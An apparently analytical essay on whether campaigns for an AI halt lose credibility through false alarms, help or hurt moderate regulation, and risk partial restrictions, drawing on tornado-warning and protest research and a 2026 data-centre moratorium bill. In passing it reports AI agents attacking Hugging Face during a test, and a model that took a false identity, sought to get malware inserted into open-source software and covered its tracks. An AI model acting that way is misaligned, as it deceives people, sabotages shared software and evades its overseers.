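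Sceptics can fairly complain that a forecast of 10% is almost impossible to refute in the time that matters for policy, because a decade in which nothing happens barely weakens a listener's belief in it. Conditional warnings are even harder to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom describes them as regarding superintelligence as almost certain doom. That is an extremely confident claim, but no number of years without a catastrophe can count against it until someone builds a superintelligence, and if it is true, nobody will survive to confirm it.

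People who warn of extinction can therefore earn trust only through smaller predictions that come true first. Suppose that, after three quiet years, an AI system breaks out of a test and attacks another company, and that this was three times as likely if the 10% warner was right about AI in general as if the warner was wrong. The listener's belief should then rise from 49% to about 74%, far more than it fell during the quiet years. The factor of three is invented, and a sceptic who blames the escape on careless engineers might think it was equally likely either way, which would give her no reason to change her mind.

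### How people respond to false alarms

Few people apply Bayes' rule when they read the news. They may remember a 10% chance of disaster as a prediction of disaster, and think less of the forecaster when nothing happens. Research on weather warnings offers some evidence of how people react, but it is mixed.

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in force. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

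Simmons and Sutter studied deaths and injuries, so they could only infer that people had stopped responding. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms helped predict whether people protected themselves, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is puzzling if people stopped responding because they had lost trust, since they would presumably have to notice the false alarms first.

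Other researchers have found no effect on behaviour. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Residents believed that tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and neither the number of warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether residents took protective action. According to Trainor and colleagues, much of the earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also failed to find that false alarms made people less likely to act.

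Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included the probability of frost.

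Even perfect advice in this game would usually have looked wrong afterwards. The best advice was to salt the roads on 45 of 60 nights, and on 29 of those 45 the roads didn't freeze. The same is true of any warning about a disaster that would do far more harm than the precaution against it. If a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a halt, no catastrophe will follow nine out of ten justified calls for a halt, whether or not governments listen.

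It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Tornado warnings come from the same agency many times a year, so people can learn its record, while calls for a halt come from a changing group of people, often years apart. But Trainor and colleagues point out that no one announces when a tornado warning turns out to be false. Opponents of a halt, by contrast, have a strong incentive to remind voters of a failed prediction about AI.

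People who shelter from a tornado that never comes have also wasted their time, while people who ignore a campaign for a halt have given up nothing. The research may therefore apply more to a pause that comes too early than to a call for one that is ignored.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A warning that people partly heed is hard to judge afterwards. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People who had worked on the repairs saw this as proof that they had succeeded. Sceptics pointed out that some countries had done much less and had hardly any more trouble.

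Campaigners who warn about AI can lose credibility they deserve to keep when their warnings partly succeed. Suppose they warn of a 50% chance of catastrophe each year, and companies respond with precautions that would halve the risk to 25%. After two years without a catastrophe, a listener who initially thought the warning was 50% likely to be right should lower that to 36%, compared with 20% if the companies had done nothing. But a listener who doesn't know about the precautions, or doubts that they work, will still lower it to 20%.

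The 1976 swine flu warning is a less ambiguous case. After an outbreak at an army base, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It had vaccinated more than 40 million people when officials suspended the programme that December over reports of a paralysing illness among recipients. The pandemic never came, and vaccination can't explain this, because most Americans had not received the vaccine. The head of the federal agency in charge lost his job. The government had acted on his warning, at great expense, so his case resembles an early AI pause more than an ignored campaign.

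The public can be more forgiving, though. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of how to balance false alarms against missed eruptions, cites the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière. The feared eruption didn't happen, but later assessments found the evacuation justified. Failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 brought lasting criticism. Experts who keep quiet to protect their reputations may therefore be putting them at greater risk, at least when people would survive the disaster to criticize the silence.

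### What became of the 2023 letter

The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause and set no date for a catastrophe, though it is easy to misremember it as predicting one within six months. AI companies ignored the request, and the passing of September 2023 didn't show that the signatories had been wrong about the danger.

The letter's threshold has held up less well, because companies have since released many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. Anyone who understood the letter to mean that the next generation of models was too dangerous to build should have become more sceptical. Its defenders can reply that the signatories wanted time to prepare for models that would be hard to control, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were the kind they had in mind. Both positions are reasonable, because the letter did not say precisely what would go wrong,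 or when, if nobody paused.

The pause letter also lost credibility when Elon Musk, one of its most famous signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared. The announcement was unrelated to forecasting, but it made it easier to suspect that some of the people calling for a pause mainly wanted time to catch up.

Concern about AI doesn't seem to have faded between the letter and the incidents of summer 2026, as it should have if these disappointments had discredited it. Clear majorities of Americans favoured caution both in July 2023 and in February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The poll questions differed, and concern might have grown faster without the letter, so this doesn't rule out a small loss of trust, though a collapse would have been hard to miss.

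The incidents of 2026 did not visibly raise public concern either, which was about as widespread in October as in February. But who gave the warnings changed, and so did the amount of attention they got. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His post got more than 172 million views, *The Week* reports. The *Financial Times* argued in an editorial that it was time to act, and the journalist Stephen Witt compared the moment to early 2020, when public health experts tried to raise the alarm about Covid.

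The incidents may nevertheless have protected the earlier campaigners' reputations. Qin, who has studied trust in weather forecasts, notes that people may not regard a warning as a false alarm if the predicted event nearly happened. Besides the Hugging Face attack, The Week describes a British government test in which an Anthropic model took on a false identity, tried to persuade someone to insert malware into open-source software, and covered its tracks when that failed. Both incidents fit the campaigners' claim that developers can't reliably control what they build, though neither shows that AI will kill everyone.

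Opponents of a slowdown relied mainly on other arguments that September, such as competition with China. President Trump came closest to the charge of crying wolf when he used the word "hoax", but he was accusing people of inventing a danger rather than of making a prediction that failed.

Opponents may have more failed warnings to cite in future. Amodei said in September 2026 that within a year a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet. This is a claim about what AI could do, so it wouldn't strictly be refuted if no takeover happened. But it has a date, and if there has been no takeover by September 2027, opponents can leave out the word "could" and present it as a failed prediction.

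### Warnings from the people who build AI

Amodei's prediction is also open to doubt because he sells the technology he warns about. Some critics suspect him of seeking regulatory capture, and others think that talk of superhuman machines is a form of advertising, since it attracts investors by making the product seem powerful enough to end the world.

The executives' position also gives some people a reason to believe them. The *Financial Times* argued that the world should listen because these executives had been competing so fiercely, and a call to slow down is more convincing from someone who stands to lose by it. How much they would lose is unclear. A slowdown that bound every company equally might hurt Anthropic very little, but Amodei also promised to bring in outside monitors, and his company has delayed the training of its latest model. These steps are more persuasive than a speech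 because Anthropic gives something up even if no rival follows.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions whether talk of extinction creates the hype around AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and people then began to worry about where faster development would lead. The analysis accepts, however, that executives can do harm by resisting regulation and recommending self-regulation.

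Even a listener who thinks the executives are completely insincere has no reason to become less worried about AI. If they would give the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning isn't evidence either way, and she should return to her earlier view. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) takes roughly this position. The digital rights group, which campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare, called the executives "self-interested billionaires" and urged Congress to listen to independent experts instead. It still wanted urgent regulation, as long as the rules didn't entrench the largest companies or undermine open-source models.

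Not everyone will judge a warning separately from the person who gives it. The charge of self-interest hardly fits campaigners for a halt, because they want to close down the AI executives' main business. But they often quote company insiders to show that the danger is real, so they could lose trust if voters come to see those insiders' warnings as marketing.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

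Some critics think warnings of extinction do harm even when people believe them. They argue that attention is limited, and that talk of a distant catastrophe draws it away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. This is almost the opposite of the worry that false alarms lead people to dismiss later warnings, because it assumes that people take the warnings seriously.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten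 real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

In the first and third experiments, the headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

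| Experiment, 2024 | What participants rated about present harms | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (3,000 people) | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Second (3,000 people) | Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Second | Their impact if they happened | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Third (4,800 people) | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
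| Third | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Third | Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Third | Their impact if they happened | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven differences suggests that alarming headlines distract people from present harms, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger group. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms immediately afterwards. The experiments didn't test what happens after years of such headlines, or after a prediction fails.

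They also can't show what happens inside institutions. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can hold two inquiries or a foundation can fund two causes from the same budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

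The greater concern about present harms also limits the damage that an unheeded warning of extinction could do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. If voters stopped believing that AI could cause extinction, most of their reasons for wanting it regulated would remain. The policies at risk would be those that only the threat of a catastrophe could justify, such as a limit on the computing power a company may use to train a model.

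## Does a radical demand help or hurt moderate AI regulation?

Most people who want governments to regulate AI want milder rules than a halt, such as requirements that companies test their models, report accidents and let outsiders check their work. A campaign for a halt could make these rules easier to pass, because they look reasonable next to a halt, or harder to pass, if voters and politicians come to see them as a first step towards stopping AI. Sociologists call both results radical flank effects, meaning effects that the most radical part of a movement has on its moderate part.

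Some campaigners count on the demand for a halt to help moderate AI regulation. The evidence for this is weaker than they might hope, mainly because most of it concerns radical tactics, such as blocking roads. A halt is a radical aim, which campaigners usually pursue by ordinary means such as open letters, lawful marches and bills. In the most directly relevant experiments, a radical aim neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt a moderate group, though it greatly reduced support for the radicals themselves.

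### Contrast, bargaining and guilt by association

A voter may think compulsory audits are drastic until she hears that other people want to ban new data centres. This contrast effect works through public opinion. Officials and companies may also deal with moderates to avoid something worse. This doesn't require anyone to like the moderates more, but the officials and companies must believe that the radicals might get their way or cause serious trouble.

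A radical demand can hurt moderates when people lump the two groups together, as in a backlash. Someone who dislikes the radicals may assume that the moderates secretly want the same thing, or that a moderate rule will lead to stricter ones.

Campaigners also talk about the Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, which is the range of policies a politician can support in public without seeming extreme. They argue that if people call for a halt often enough, the range shifts, and a policy such as licensing moves from its edge towards its middle. Such a shift takes years of repetition, whereas a contrast can work within minutes. It is also much harder to test, because almost any change in a debate over several years could count as a shift.

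### Who paid for the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea of radical flank effects in 1984, in a study of donations to American civil rights groups. He thought militant black organisations had drawn white supporters to the moderate ones, whereas many people believed the militants had frightened them away. He later extended his argument into a book.

In his book, Haines tracked the income that seven civil rights organisations received from outside the movement between 1952 and 1970, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990). The National Urban League was the most moderate and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee the most radical. From 1957 the moderate groups generally received more outside income, while the income of the more radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had driven donors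 towards the moderates. He saw the same process in Congress, which passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis. Both laws met long-standing demands of the moderate groups.

The figures are weak evidence. Haines had to estimate or omit 46% of the income data, and his seven organisations did not include the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, whose militancy was important to his argument. Donors may have given more in the 1960s simply because civil rights were constantly in the news. Even if Haines was right about Congress, legislators were responding to unrest as well as to demands, and no comparable unrest accompanies the campaign for an AI halt.

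### Radical aims and radical tactics

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who hears about the radicals. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) also varied aims and tactics separately, which makes their work unusually relevant to AI.

In the first experiment, 1,116 participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. The group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated how much they supported it. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, did the same for climate change. The radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year,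 and the radical tactics included throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees.

The table shows average support for the moderate group, depending on what participants had read about the other one.

| The other group's aim and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aim, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aim, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
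| Radical aim, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aim, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics slightly raised support for the moderates. Averaged over both aims, the increase was 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second, or about 0.14 standard deviations in each. Radical aims had no significant effect on support in either experiment.

A campaign that asks for a halt through letters and bills most resembles the third row. Support for the moderate group was 0.2 and 1.8 points higher there than in the first row. If the four groups were about the same size, differences this small could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, a radical aim made participants identify more with the moderate group, but this did not recur in the larger second experiment.

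In the animal rights experiment, the first group had much less support when its aim was radical. Its average support was 4.46 when it wanted better farms and 2.53 when it wanted an end to eating animals. Radical tactics reduced its support by only half as much. If AI is similar, demanding a halt will make groups such as PauseAI much less popular than they could be, but will have very little effect on the reputation of a group that asks for audits.

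Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than demands because the public trusts what activists do more than what they say they want. They also point out that their design makes the contrast between the two groups easier to notice. Participants read about both groups within minutes, while a voter may hear about a halt and an audit bill months apart. Nobody in the experiments was trying to mislead participants. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same. The benefit might grow if moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals.

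### Results that conflict even for tactics

Two of the same researchers had earlier concluded, in *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), that extreme protest actions reduce popular support for social movements. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, describes three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Support fell because people identified less with the movement. This is compatible with the later finding, since activists who block a road can become less popular themselves and still make a calmer group look better.

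The abstract lists inflammatory rhetoric among the extreme tactics, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. A campaigner who calls AI developers murderers might therefore lose support without breaking any law. A sober warning that AI could cause human extinction is different from such rhetoric, and these experiments are a poor guide to its effects.

Later experiments have had mixed results on whether radicals help moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented newspaper articles about a campaign for sustainable food at a British university and an American campaign against fracking. The presence of radicals increased support for the moderates among 485 British participants. Among 455 Americans, it reduced support for the radicals but did not increase support for the moderates. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement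 and Climate Mitigation Policies*, reports no benefit for a moderate climate group.

Campaigners ultimately want a law, so it also matters how radicals affect support for policies. The effects found in experiments range from none to mild harm. The preprint found that extreme protests reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax. In two studies with 178 and 511 participants, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against climate action in general. *Out of the labs and into the streets*, an American experiment on protests by scientists, found that breaking the law instead of marching legally made no difference to support for ending new oil and gas drilling. These experiments give a moderate legislator little reason to expect that radicals will win her bill more votes.

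### Two radical climate groups in the real world

The best-known study of a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group whose members climbed gantries above London's orbital motorway in November 2022 and stopped traffic for much of a week. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

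Ostarek and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Citing that version, the Climate Emergency Fund's *Literature Review* (2026) gives a slightly larger rise in the share of people who supported the organisation's goals, from 50.4% to 53.7%. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the result.

News coverage of a United Nations climate conference that began the same week might explain the rise. Social Change Lab replies that the conference should have affected support for both Friends of the Earth and climate policies, but growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated only with support for Friends of the Earth. This is a fair point, though people who started following the news more closely might have noticed both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. It also means the study found no benefit on the measure closest to regulation,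 since the relationship between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies was slightly negative and too weak to distinguish from zero.

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied a longer record, from Germany, in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets, to test how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. In the 30 days after coverage of the radicals increased, articles became more favourable to the moderates than coverage of the moderates alone would have predicted. Comments on left-leaning outlets did too, but those on right-leaning outlets became less favourable, and none of the gains lasted.

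A similar split would be a problem for AI regulation in the United States, where a bill needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate. But party made no difference in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. Both German groups also wanted action on climate change, so they again differed mainly in tactics.

Just Stop Oil's later history is more informative about guilt by association. Its main demand, that the government stop licensing new oil and gas projects, was also the policy of the Labour Party, then in opposition. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) report that the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Between May and July 2023, the public went from narrowly supporting a ban on new licences to opposing it, mostly because Conservative voters changed their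 minds.

The protesters may not have caused this. In a survey of 250 people, only 17 could say roughly what Just Stop Oil wanted, and Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security were more important. By February 2025 more people supported the ban than opposed it, and Labour, by then in government, had kept the policy. So although only 16% of the public liked Just Stop Oil, the attempt to tie Labour to the group did no obvious lasting damage.

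The protests may also have got people talking about licences. The number of British newspaper articles mentioning licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. People who hope to move the Overton window want roughly this effect. But the extra attention also gave the government an audience for its case against the ban, so a wider debate doesn't necessarily move in the direction campaigners want.

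### Are there any moderates to help?

Leicht objects that these comparisons don't fit AI, because there is no one in Congress for the radicals to help. A moderate climate politician wants what the protesters want, only more slowly or by gentler means, but the moderate Democrats who denounced the data-centre moratorium did not offer a softer version of it. Senator Elissa Slotkin had her own AI proposal, but Leicht thinks it shared so little with the moratorium that it seemed to be about a different subject.

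This describes Congress's reaction in the first days well, but it doesn't show that there are no moderates. Leicht is one, since he takes catastrophic risks seriously and offers milder rules as the alternative to a pause. Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote state safety bills, are also moderates.

The objection also weakens Leicht's own fear that the moratorium will hurt other policies. If voters don't see Slotkin's and Sanders's proposals as parts of one movement, his can't make hers look better by comparison, but they also have little reason to hold his against her. Leicht could reply that opponents will claim the two are connected whether or not they are, as the Conservatives did with Labour.

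Second, Leicht objects to what moderates would borrow from a halt campaign. He believes a diluted halt could be worse than none, because a restriction in one country would push development into others. A weak climate law, by contrast, still cuts some emissions, so a climate activist can welcome almost any compromise. Leicht also expects moderates to adopt the popular arguments about jobs and leave out the catastrophic risks that safety advocates care about most.

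That is a strong argument against compromising on a smaller moratorium. It is less convincing against the radical flank effect in general, since a legislator who wants to look moderate next to Sanders can propose audits instead of a weaker ban. Leicht accepts that good policy usually has bad ideas on either side of it. He also says that until then Congress had mostly heard fairly moderate safety proposals on one side and blanket opposition to regulation on the other. This put the moderate proposals at one end of the debate, which is the best reason to think a more radical demand could be useful. Leicht would find the strategy more persuasive if the demand were sounder, less prominent and less closely tied to the political fringes.

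### The case for pressure from outside

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk have mostly worked behind the scenes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and they disagree about whether to build a public movement. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argued for one in 2023 by comparing AI with animal welfare, where she had worked before. Meat companies negotiate with the Humane League, a group that campaigns for better conditions for animals, partly because more radical activists might otherwise break into their farms at night and film what they find. Public anger could similarly make AI companies keen to have independent experts test their models, whereas experts now have to ask for access.

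Elmore recommended demanding a halt because that demand is hard to misunderstand, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules that companies write for themselves. A call to stop also shifts the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that a system is safe before building it. She thinks the details of a law can wait because legislators will settle them anyway.

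PauseAI adds an example from its conference at the European Parliament, where a member told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. PauseAI reported this single conversation while explaining why it deserves more support. The account is still easy to believe, because politicians rarely take on a powerful industry for a cause their voters don't care about. But a large campaign for compulsory testing could give her the same support. The example therefore supports public pressure in general, and the only advantage of demanding a halt here is that the message is simpler than a milder demand.

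A halt is simple to explain, but the main reason for it, extinction risk, doesn't move many people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Extinction was again the least effective theme, scoring 14 out of 100 for making people willing to act.

Elmore took the risk of guilt by association seriously but expected it to shrink as AI became a bigger subject, because no single group would then represent everyone who was worried. She most feared that the issue would become partisan. She imagined Donald Trump calling for a pause and his opponents rejecting it for that reason. In 2026 Sanders called for restrictions and Trump denounced them, the reverse of the party split she had imagined.

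The size of the radical group could also matter. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on radical groups as different as Hamas and New York Radical Women, argues that weak ones tend to help their movements and strong ones tend to provoke a backlash. PauseAI had spent or raised about $600,000 since 2023, so it is weak. By this argument, the halt campaign would help moderates most while it is small, and could hurt them if it recruits successfully. The theory mostly concerns groups with far more extreme methods, though, and a large petition is unlikely to frighten people the way an armed faction does.

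The research on radical tactics, including the evidence that extreme protest makes activists disliked, would become relevant if the public came to associate the campaign with threats by a few activists. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by someone connected with the protest group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

### Have moderates used the halt as a contrast?

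Nobody seems to have tested the radical flank effect on AI directly. The closest evidence is a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, which its sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, describes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. In the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), support for banning local data centres falls from 57% to 38% when standards are also an option.

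About a third of the support for a ban therefore seems to come from people who would settle for less. This gives companies a reason to bargain. A developer that wants to build a data centre in a hostile town could accept safety standards to win over some residents, though standards for AI models would do little for those who mainly object to noise or electricity bills. The poll result doesn't prove that the ban made standards more attractive. To show that, the pollsters would have to compare people who had heard about a ban with people who had not.

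Some moderates, including Amodei and Leicht, have contrasted their proposals with a halt. Whether this won anyone over is unknown. Opponents have instead treated moderate proposals as if they were a halt. When Amodei called for pacing, House Speaker Mike Johnson responded by attacking a moratorium. There is no well-documented case of a legislator persuading colleagues to accept a testing bill to avoid a halt. Such bargains often happen in private, but a threat to pass a moratorium would have had little effect in 2026, when everyone in Congress could see that it lacked the votes.

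## What happens if the campaign wins only a partial restriction?

A campaign for a global halt might end with only one country halting AI development, or merely with that country building fewer data centres. Some critics fear this more than outright defeat, because a restriction that binds only some developers could move dangerous work to people who take less care.

Their fear is reasonable if one country stops for a long time. If the United States halted alone, a Chinese competitor would probably catch up within about a year. A short halt or a slowdown carries less of this risk. Unless most of the restricted work moves elsewhere, the work that does move would have to become much riskier to cancel out the risk avoided by stopping the rest. The shortage of advanced chips also limits how much can move. But nobody has measured how much frontier AI work would move, or how much riskier it would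 become.

### How a global demand shrinks

Leicht opposes the campaign mainly because he expects it to win a partial restriction instead of a global halt. A global halt needs an enforceable treaty, which is the hardest part to get. Any country that refused to sign could attract the investment that the others turned away, and he doubts that the United States has enough goodwill among its allies, or enough power over China, to get every country to sign quickly.

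A domestic law needs only Congress and the president. Leicht expects that if its sponsors had a majority before a treaty existed, they would pass the law, boast about it in the next presidential primaries and promise to deal with other countries later.

The sponsors' allies would also shape the details. People who worry about jobs, electricity bills or the power of big companies are more numerous and better organised than people who worry about extinction, so they would usually win when the two groups disagreed. Leicht imagines a law that stops construction at home but allows chip exports, or one that restricts what companies sell but not what they develop internally.

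The origins of the data-centre moratorium support his point about allies. People worried about extinction gained a bill, but they had joined a cause that others had started for different reasons. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, called for a national moratorium in October 2025, and Sanders took it up in the following months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When Denver announced its own moratorium in February 2026, Sanders welcomed it in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement that began with land, water and electricity costs. A month later, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, he and Ocasio-Cortez presented their bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity.

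### What the data-centre bill would do

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre in the United States. It covers every site where companies develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

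The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met a list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, ensure that workers share in the wealth AI creates, and prevent AI from displacing them. They would also have to ensure that new data centres create union jobs, win local consent, receive no subsidies, and do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment.

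| Provision | What it would restrict | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on building and upgrading | Growth in American computing power | Training in existing data centres, and research into better algorithms |
| Approval before release (a condition for ending the ban) | Products that companies offer to customers | Models that companies test or use internally |
| Ban on exporting chips for AI | Sales to countries without comparable laws | Chips that foreign owners already have |
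| Quarterly reports | Nothing directly | Training runs and the abilities of models, which the reports need not mention |

The bill therefore wouldn't halt frontier AI even in the United States. A company could move chips from serving customers to training its next model, and get more from the same chips by improving its algorithms. But progress would slow as computing power ran short. In September, Sanders and Casar introduced a separate bill that would pause training, which is much closer to what campaigners want.

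Requiring approval before release would also not address some of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so that requirement wouldn't have covered them.

The reporting duty illustrates Bostrom's worry about rules that add paperwork without addressing the real dangers. The energy secretary would have to publish each data centre's water use, noise levels, cooling chemicals, wages and sources of finance, but nothing about the models inside. Campaigners could reply that the secretary would also gain powers to inspect data centres and demand documents, powers that a later law could extend to training runs.

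Critics object most strongly to the export ban. As soon as the bill became law, it would ban exports of American AI chips to any country without laws comparable to those on the sponsors' list. The United States doesn't have those laws itself, and Britain or Japan might have to adopt American-style rules on union labour and electricity bills before they could buy chips. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the technology policy group Public Knowledge argues that this would waste American influence over the chip supply, which the government could instead use to negotiate an agreement on AI safety. Leicht adds that the ban would do nothing to stop chip production from gradually moving out of American reach.

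Purser shares many of Sanders's concerns but thinks that one bill can't address them all. She also finds the bill's definition too broad, because AI accounted for only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025, and many of the sites covered also handle shopping, banking or video. Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, goes further, arguing that none of the sponsors' worries justifies a construction ban. That is too dismissive of the worry about extinction. If more computing power produces more dangerous models, limiting construction is a crude way to slow their development.

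### What Congress passed instead

In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that asked state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the power infrastructure they need. The bill got 57 votes in the Senate, three fewer than it needed, because most Democrats thought it was too weak. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

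Congress then put a stronger version into a much larger law that speeds up permits for energy projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026), and Trump signed it on 3 December. New data centres must now plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own supply. According to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, the White House expects the law to lead to more data centres, and some communities may have fewer ways to stop them. Senator Angus King, who would have liked to change parts of the law, defended it in TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* as "the bill that we can get right now".

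Leicht's account of coalitions fits this outcome well, since legislators agreed about electricity bills and left out extinction. But the outcome is poor evidence that the halt campaign backfired, because many politicians and companies wanted faster permits anyway. It also doesn't match his more specific fear that Congress will rush a moratorium through before the primaries. The moratorium has not left committee, so a badly designed national halt is still hypothetical. Leicht also thinks one is unlikely, though he expects that a serious upheaval caused by AI could change that.

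### Where restricted work can go

If a partial restriction passes, developers can escape it by moving abroad. Purser gives the example of Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their demands on energy and land. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser also cites a forecast that data-centre capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years.

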